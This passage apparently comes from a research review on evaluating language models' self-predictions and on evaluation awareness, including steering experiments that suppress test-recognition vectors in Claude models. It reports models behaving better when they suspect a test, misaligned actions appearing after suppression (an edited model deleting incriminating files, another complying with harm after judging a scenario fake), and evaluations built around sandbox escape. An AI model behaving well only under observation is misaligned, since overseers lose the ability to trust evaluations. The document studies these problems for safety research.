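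The answers still drifted somewhat. When the old and new behaviour called for different predictions, the model's predictions matched its new behaviour 79%, 82% and 63% of the time on the three tasks, even though every label described its old behaviour. Without the penalty, its predictions fitted the old behaviour better. In another test, the model learned answers to nonsense questions but saw no examples of predictions about them. It still correctly predicted how removing the hint would affect its answer 90.5% of the time.

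These results make sense if the model predicts what it would have answered without the hint by answering the question as if the hint were absent. Its predictions would then change whenever its answers did. Activation patching supports this, since patches that changed the model's answer tended to change its prediction in the same direction. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.53 for a model trained without the penalty. But Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on a single kind of cue, so it isn't clear how far the ability extends.

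### Training the reasoning instead

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write more informative chains of thought. A separate model, the simulator, read the reasoning and predicted how the trained model would answer a related question, so the trained model did not have to predict anything about itself. When the simulator was wrong, the trained model rewrote its reasoning, for example to mention a hint that had influenced it. Training then made reasoning that helped the simulator more likely and reasoning that misled it less likely.

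Training gpt-oss-120b raised the simulator's G-mean by about 35 points when the related question was the same question without a hint. For more general changes, such as asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals, training raised accuracy by only about 2 points. G-mean and accuracy are different measures, so the two gains are only roughly comparable.

The general result is also weaker than it looks. On two of the four datasets, a simulator that saw only the original answer improved as well, so the gain there came from more consistent answers, not better reasoning. On the other two, the advantage of seeing the reasoning rose from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3.0.

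Hints are easier because the simulator can learn from one added sentence whether the hint changed the answer, while no single sentence can prepare it for every related question. Hase and Potts saw no transfer between the two settings. Even among hints, training worked much better for those that favoured an answer than for those that argued against one. Qwen3-235B's G-mean rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against. This suggests that the model learned to report a particular kind of influence. Karvonen and colleagues' training on varied edits did carry over to hint tests, and they knew of no earlier training in causal self-report that had transferred to an entirely new setting.

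### Comparing the model with an outsider

If a model predicts its own outputs accurately after training, that doesn't show it has privileged access to its own behavior, because another model might learn to predict those outputs just as well from the same examples. Binder and colleagues designed a test to distinguish privileged access from what any model could learn from the examples.

1. Train a model on examples of its own behaviour.
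2. Train a second model, the outsider, on the same examples of the first model's behaviour.
3. Ask both to predict the first model's behaviour on new tasks.
4. Repeat the test with the roles reversed.

If each model has privileged access to itself, it should predict its own behavior better than the other model does. A model that was simply better at prediction would predict both models' behavior more accurately.

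| Study | What the models predicted | Target on itself | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Properties of Llama 70B's short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Binder and colleagues | Properties of GPT-4o's short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Binder and colleagues | Whether Llama 70B's answer would give way to user pressure | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |
| Li and colleagues | Effect of activation patching on Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% (Llama 8B) |
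| Li and colleagues | Effect of removing a hint on Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% (Llama 8B) |

*Looking Inward* found that a model can predict its own short answers more accurately than another model can. But on the task closest to a prompt edit, which covered hints and follow-ups such as "Are you sure?", the other model did slightly better. Later papers often cite only the first result, as Hase and Potts do.

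The large advantage that Li and colleagues found on hints seems to contradict this, but their task also asked for the new answer. Without the hint, Qwen would give its ordinary answer to the exam question, which it can find by answering the question. An outsider has to learn which questions Qwen gets wrong and which wrong answers it gives. Knowing the ordinary answer also helps predict whether removing the hint would change Qwen's answer, since a hint that agrees with the ordinary answer usually makes no difference.

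This might also explain why Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage with the same two models on more varied behaviours. Their questions were often about long responses, which a model can't work out internally before replying. But this explanation doesn't account for why Binder and colleagues found no advantage in their pressure test, where the answers were short.

*Looking Inward* also reports that more data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. But *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that a model may predict itself better just because the two models had different training data or learn in different ways. Reversing the roles rules out the explanation that one model is a stronger predictor in general, but each model may still learn its own patterns of behaviour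 more easily.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues shows how much similarity between models matters. They trained several models to describe what individual features in Llama-3.1-8B's activations represent. Llama-3-8B, an earlier version, scored 77.0 out of 100, about the same as Llama-3.1-8B itself (76.2), while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 74.1 at best. The advantage was therefore not exclusive to the model being described, at least on this task. Similarity may also explain part of the patching result, because the predictor receives an activation from Qwen in a form that Qwen already uses and Llama has to be trained to interpret.

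Guo and colleagues provide evidence that doesn't depend on comparing two trained predictors. They trained Qwen to predict its own behaviour using labels that described Llama's, while keeping its answers close to the original Qwen's. The two models' labels agreed on only 53% of examples. Qwen's predictions matched its own behaviour better than they matched Llama's. Their accuracy was 69%, compared with 88% when the labels came from Qwen. A model that had only learned from its labels would have matched Llama better, so Qwen's predictions must have drawn partly on its own way of answering.

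The strongest evidence for privileged access therefore comes from short answers. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator can get such answers just by running the prompt.

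## Claims that no rerun can check

For some counterfactual questions, there is no altered prompt to run. The main example involves evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test. If a model behaves well in a safety test and believes it is being tested, an evaluator wants to know whether it would have behaved the same without that belief. "Belief" here means whatever internal state makes the model treat a situation as a test.

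The question matters more now that models often write that they suspect a test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) describes 100 "honeypot" prompts that tempt a model to misbehave when it seems able to escape notice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it suspected a test in over 80% of its responses and took no misaligned actions. The older Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions on about 11% of the prompts. The newer model could be better behaved, better at recognising tests, or both. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* quotes Anthropic as saying that the model "would generally behave unusually well" after noticing a test.

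### Why rewriting the prompt does not settle it

An evaluator could add "This is not a test" to the prompt, but real users rarely write this, so it may only make the model more suspicious. Removing clues is more promising. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness of being tested disappeared, even in capable open-weight models, when researchers removed instructions about the model's own thinking from the system prompt. But the paper also presents evidence that awareness can affect behaviour without appearing in the text, so a model that stops mentioning tests may still recognise them.

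Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a more direct attempt. Researchers made coding prompts from training look like real use by rewriting the user's message and adding parts of the software that surrounds the deployed model. The edits reduced certain presentation habits, such as flagging minor decisions as judgement calls. But readings from a natural-language autoencoder showed only a modest fall in grader awareness, the related belief that something is scoring the work. The edits altered several parts of the prompt at once, and must have changed the behaviour partly by some means other than reducing grader awareness.

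Anthropic also compared simulated safety audits with real sessions from its coding tool, Claude Code. Audits built from real sessions got about the same awareness scores from probes as the real sessions did. But the autoencoder still detected much more awareness in the audits, and when asked in a follow-up question, the model rated the audits as much more likely to be evaluations. An evaluator who used only the probes would have concluded that the audits passed for real use.

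Some scenarios would look suspicious even if they were real. Anthropic points out that a model might suspect a test even if it really found a note from an earlier instance of itself about ways to undermine the security of its sandbox, the closed environment it runs in. Removing that suspicion could therefore give a wrong prediction of what the model would do in the real event. Anthropic can't yet tell how often this applies, because it lacks a reliable source of real transcripts with comparably high stakes.

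At the other extreme, a test can be identical to something a user might send. Zvi argues in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model also improved in parts of its evaluation where it had no context to help it recognise a test. This is good evidence that awareness of being tested doesn't explain all of the improvement, but it covers only situations that evaluators can reproduce exactly.

### Suppressing the representation of a test

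Anthropic has tried to remove the belief by steering, which here means subtracting a vector from the model's activations. The experiment on Sonnet 4.5 had four steps.

1. Choose vectors that might represent a test. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". Four came from contrastive pairs, which are two prompts that differ in the concept of interest. For example, researchers subtracted the activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario" from the one at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario".
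2. Subtract one vector at every token position while the model responds. The researchers adjusted the strength by hand to get large effects without making the text incoherent, and excluded garbled responses.
3. Count how often the model voices suspicion and how often it takes a misaligned action.
4. Repeat with ten random autoencoder features of the same size as the chosen features.

The June 2026 experiment on Mythos 5 used different controls. Researchers built five vectors from unrelated sentence pairs, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station".

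| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Test material | 100 honeypot prompts | 200 audit scenarios, chosen to include more with voiced suspicion |
| Suppressed vectors | 14 | 3 |
| Voiced suspicion | Fell for every vector | Fell significantly for one vector |
| Misaligned behaviour | Rose from 0% to at most 8–9% | Average score rose for two vectors |
| Effect of controls on misaligned behaviour | None | Comparable to the strongest vector's effect, or smaller |

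Most of the Sonnet 4.5 vectors produced misaligned actions on 1–5% of prompts or on none. A rate of 1% is a single prompt, so the smallest increases are weak evidence. The largest are harder to dismiss, because none of the random features produced any misaligned action. But these controls matched the size of the autoencoder features, not that of the contrastive vectors. The contrastive vectors varied in size, so a strong effect from one of them might be partly due to its larger size.

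The effect also depended on the test. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, suppression raised the misaligned rate from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. On a test about financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero. A snapshot from earlier in Sonnet 4.5's training was more sensitive to suppression and sometimes exceeded Sonnet 4's rate on the honeypots. Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on awareness and that it also improved for other reasons.

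The Mythos 5 result is weaker evidence. If subtracting a vector from an unrelated pair of sentences can raise the misalignment score by a similar amount, the increase may have little to do with tests. The fall in voiced suspicion is more convincing, because the controls did not consistently raise or lower suspicion.

Anthropic cites the generally limited changes in behaviour as one reason to trust its assessment of Mythos 5. That reasoning holds only if suppression removed the belief. Two of the three vectors did not significantly reduce even voiced suspicion, so the small changes they caused are poor evidence of how the model behaves without that belief.

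Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 describe similar experiments. *Avoiding Steering Awareness by Optimizing Steering* quotes the Opus 4.6 finding of a modest rise in misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts. In June 2026, Anthropic reported significantly more voiced awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, but only modest effects on behaviour so far.

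Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) uses an autoencoder to compare the model's activations with what it writes. In some transcripts, the readings suggested that the model took the environment to be a fake one, built to test whether it would refuse, and it complied anyway. Awareness of being tested can therefore accompany worse behaviour as well as better. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* likewise notes that models may comply more readily with harmful prompts when there seem to be no real consequences.

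### From the edited run to the claim

To conclude that a model would have misbehaved without the belief, an evaluator has to accept three claims.

1. The vector tracks the belief that the situation is a test.
2. Subtracting it removes that belief and changes nothing else relevant.
3. The edited model behaves as the ordinary model would without the belief.

There is reasonable evidence that models represent something related to tests. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* finds that linear probes can separate test prompts from deployment prompts in Llama-3.3-70B. In Mythos 5, all the awareness measures were higher for scenarios that another model rated as more suspicious. But the measures correlated only weakly with one another, so they may be noisy or may capture different kinds of awareness.

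*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* gives the second possibility some support. It distinguishes reasoning that treats a prompt as a test of ability from reasoning that treats it as a test of safety. On a set of prompts called FORTRESS, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote about a test of ability. A vector that mixes the two kinds of reasoning could therefore raise or lower compliance, depending on which kind it suppresses more.

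A model that voices less suspicion may still believe it is being tested, because the vector might only stop it from writing about that belief. Sources disagree about how much the writing itself matters. Jonnalagadda (2026) cites a study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which adding or removing sentences about being tested had limited effects on the behaviour of open-weight models. Bharadwaj, summarising work by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, reports that voicing awareness of a test inflates a model's measured safety.

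The claim that the edit changes nothing else is harder to support. Random controls can rule out that any edit of that size causes misbehaviour, but not that the chosen vector also represents a second concept. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility for both models, but argues that it is unlikely for Sonnet 4.5 because the contrastive prompts did not mention good or bad behaviour. That argument is weaker for Mythos 5, because the vector with the clearest effect came from prompts about an agent that behaves differently when observed. Another Mythos 5 vector came from contrasting testing with conversation, and Anthropic cites Aranguri and Bloom's finding that it may also make a model more conversational and friendly.

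Researchers also tried nine steering strategies, four of them copied from Claude system cards, on the open-weight model Kimi-K2.5. Only the contrast between fiction and reality transferred, and it changed harmfulness along with awareness. A new strategy moved awareness both up and down but reduced harm at every strength, so the change in awareness can't fully explain the reduction in harm.

Researchers can investigate such mixtures by splitting the vector. *Steering Towards Automated Grading Degrades Alignment* separates the idea of a machine grader from the idea of grading for correctness by removing each direction's overlap with the other. It then compares the parts with a random vector of the same size. The same procedure could separate awareness from friendliness if researchers know which second concept to look for.

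Subtraction can also overshoot. If activations along a vector average 3 in tests and 1 in real use, subtracting 2 everywhere brings the test average down to 1, but a token that was already at 1 falls to −1. The edited model may then treat parts of the prompt as more certainly real than it would in any ordinary conversation. Or the edit may produce an activation unlike those that occur naturally, which doesn't represent how real the prompt seems.

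Some transcripts from the edited models raise doubts about whether the models still behave normally. With one vector suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 deleted incriminating files without reasoning about it in the text. Anthropic says this is unusual when the unedited model misbehaves on such prompts, and suggests that the edit may have made the model take every available action without considering the ethics, or slightly damaged its reasoning. The edited Mythos 5 often identified a concern in its reasoning but went ahead anyway in its final output. This could be how the model acts when it is under no pressure from a test, or a side effect of the edit.

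Anthropic also tested whether the chosen features matter when the model isn't edited, by sampling ten responses to each honeypot prompt from the earlier Sonnet 4.5 snapshot. Among responses with no voiced suspicion, the strength of the features predicted which ones were misaligned only slightly better than chance. This is evidence that the features play some role in the unedited model, but a much smaller one than the steering results alone might suggest.

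Because of these uncertainties, the measured rate of misbehaviour could be higher or lower than the true rate without the belief. Suppose suppression removes the belief in half of the runs, has no side effects, and raises misbehaviour from 0% to 4%. If misbehaviour occurs only in runs where the belief is gone, the true rate without it is 8%. But if suppression removes the belief in every run and also makes the model more obedient, the true rate could be far below 4%.

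### An agent whose surroundings must respond

A claim about an agent can be untestable even when the prompt is easy to change. Suppose an agent asked a supplier for a discount, and an evaluator wants to know what would have happened if the agent had been instructed to threaten legal action. The model can write the threatening email, but the log contains no reply to it. Someone has to invent the reply, and everything the agent does next depends on it.

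A saved copy of a file system can respond to new commands much as the original would have, but people can't be restored this way. In the most artificial of the Mythos 5 audits, a second instance of Mythos 5 acted as the auditor and simulated every user message and tool result. The outcome of such a run depends on the auditor as well as the agent, so an evaluator should try several plausible replies and report how much the result varies. If the agent sends the threat in every run but the dispute escalates in only half, the claim that the agent would send the email is much safer than the claim that the dispute would escalate.

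Simulated environments can also bring back the problem of evaluation awareness. The Mythos 5 audits built from real coding sessions produced the least awareness of any of the audits, but still more than real use did on two of the three measures. An agent that recognizes a simulation may not act more carefully. Anthropic now tests whether models take seriously harmful actions after concluding that their situation is not real, and found that Mythos 5 did so significantly more often than Mythos 5.1.

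### A model that is no longer available

Bike4Mind's archive page *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that access to both models was suspended on 12 June 2026 after a US government export-control directive, while their system card stayed public. During such a suspension, outside evaluators have only the card and any outputs they saved, though the developer still has the weights and could run an altered prompt for them. If nobody keeps the weights, nobody can run the altered prompt, and claims about its output can be checked only against the surviving records.

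After a model is withdrawn, its records can support a comparison between two versions of a prompt if they happen to include both, but the users who wrote one version may differ from those who wrote the other. Reweighting the recorded outputs requires access to the model. A forecaster trained before the withdrawal can still make predictions without that access, but nobody can check the new ones.

The records must also show which model produced each response. Some requests to Fable 5 went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code noted the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer. Someone who saved only the answers could mistake Opus's behaviour for Fable's.

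Running a close relative in place of the missing model is risky because the two may behave differently. Suppressing the same vectors in the two Sonnet 4.5 snapshots, which came from the same training process, increased misaligned actions significantly more in the earlier one. A successor trained separately could differ by more.

### Trusting a method because it works elsewhere

An evaluator who can't check an answer by rerunning the model may still be able to test the method on questions where a rerun is possible. The proxy argument is that accurate answers to those questions justify some trust in the method's other answers. Anyone with the model could run the edits used in tests like those of Karvonen and colleagues, so these tests matter mainly if success on them carries over to questions that reruns can't settle.

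Suppression could be tested on beliefs that text can reliably create, such as a belief about the user's profession. Researchers would run prompts with and without the information and measure the true change in how often a behaviour occurs. They would then suppress the belief in the runs that contain the information and check whether the rate matches the one measured without it. Suppose the typical error across 20 such beliefs is 5 percentage points. If suppressing the model's belief that it is being tested later raises misbehaviour by 8 points, that estimate is uncertain by at least 5 points and possibly much more.

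The test is informative only if it resembles the case that can't be checked. Researchers should use the same model and the same rule for choosing vectors and strengths, and fix that rule before they see the final result. They should include beliefs that have no effect on the behaviour, because otherwise a method that always increases misbehaviour could appear accurate. They should also include beliefs that the model has to infer from clues scattered through a long prompt, since it often recognises a test this way. The method should also work on kinds of belief that weren't used to develop it.

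Researchers can get a closer match by training a model to behave one way when it sees signs of a test and another way when it doesn't. They can then remove those signs to get the correct answer and score suppression against it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* studies a model trained to respond to evaluation in this way. It separates vectors for recognising the situation from vectors for choosing an action, and finds that adding a recognition vector makes the model act more as it does in tests without a proportional increase in voiced awareness. This is evidence that behaviour and voiced awareness can change separately, but training may have created a simpler link between recognition and behaviour than an ordinary model has.

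Several related methods have failed to transfer to new settings. Levy and colleagues' forecaster did much worse on new datasets, and the activation tools that helped uncover trained-in quirks gave no benefit on CHIVE's natural behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues add that results on trained-in behaviours can vary significantly with how researchers trained them into the model. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that the effect of steering test awareness on safety varies between models, so success on one model is limited evidence about another.

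Proxy tests also have a selection problem that more testing can't remove. Researchers can check only beliefs that a prompt can create, and prompts don't reliably create the belief of interest. That belief may depend on many more clues, or the model may represent it in several places at once. A proxy test is therefore better at ruling methods out than at showing that they work. If suppression can't reproduce the effect of telling a model the user's profession, researchers have little reason to trust it for a model's belief about whether it is being tested.

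### What a report of such a claim should include

Researchers should begin a report by stating which counterfactual they estimate, since a model's behaviour without suspicion can differ from its behaviour in a real event. They should describe how they measured awareness before and after the edit, preferably with more than one measure. They should also report how many vectors and strengths they tried, with the results for all of them. If they report only the vector with the largest effect out of 14, for example, readers can't tell whether that effect was typical.

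The report should give the effects of the controls beside the main result, in the same units. It should also give the numbers of prompts there, because a model with a true misalignment rate of 3% would still take no misaligned actions in 100 prompts about one time in twenty. Finally, it should state whether anyone has tested the method on cases with known answers, and whether the method's likely errors would make the estimate too high or too low.

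The wording should stay close to the measurement. Other researchers with the weights can check the claim that "suppressing this vector raised misaligned actions from 0 to 8 in 100 prompts, while ten random vectors produced none." The claim that "the model would misbehave 8% of the time if it thought nobody was testing it" depends on all three steps of the inference. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* similarly argues that some verdicts in that model's assessment are more confident than the methods justify. It adds that the evaluators came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

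A developer may also decide that a test result is too misleading to publish in full. Anthropic did this with Claude Haiku 4.5, and Willison quotes its explanation. The model often voiced awareness of being tested in three families of extreme scenarios, including blackmail, so Anthropic did not trust the results to show how it would behave in real situations of that kind. Withholding the results avoids false reassurance, but publishing them with the awareness rates would let outsiders judge the problem.
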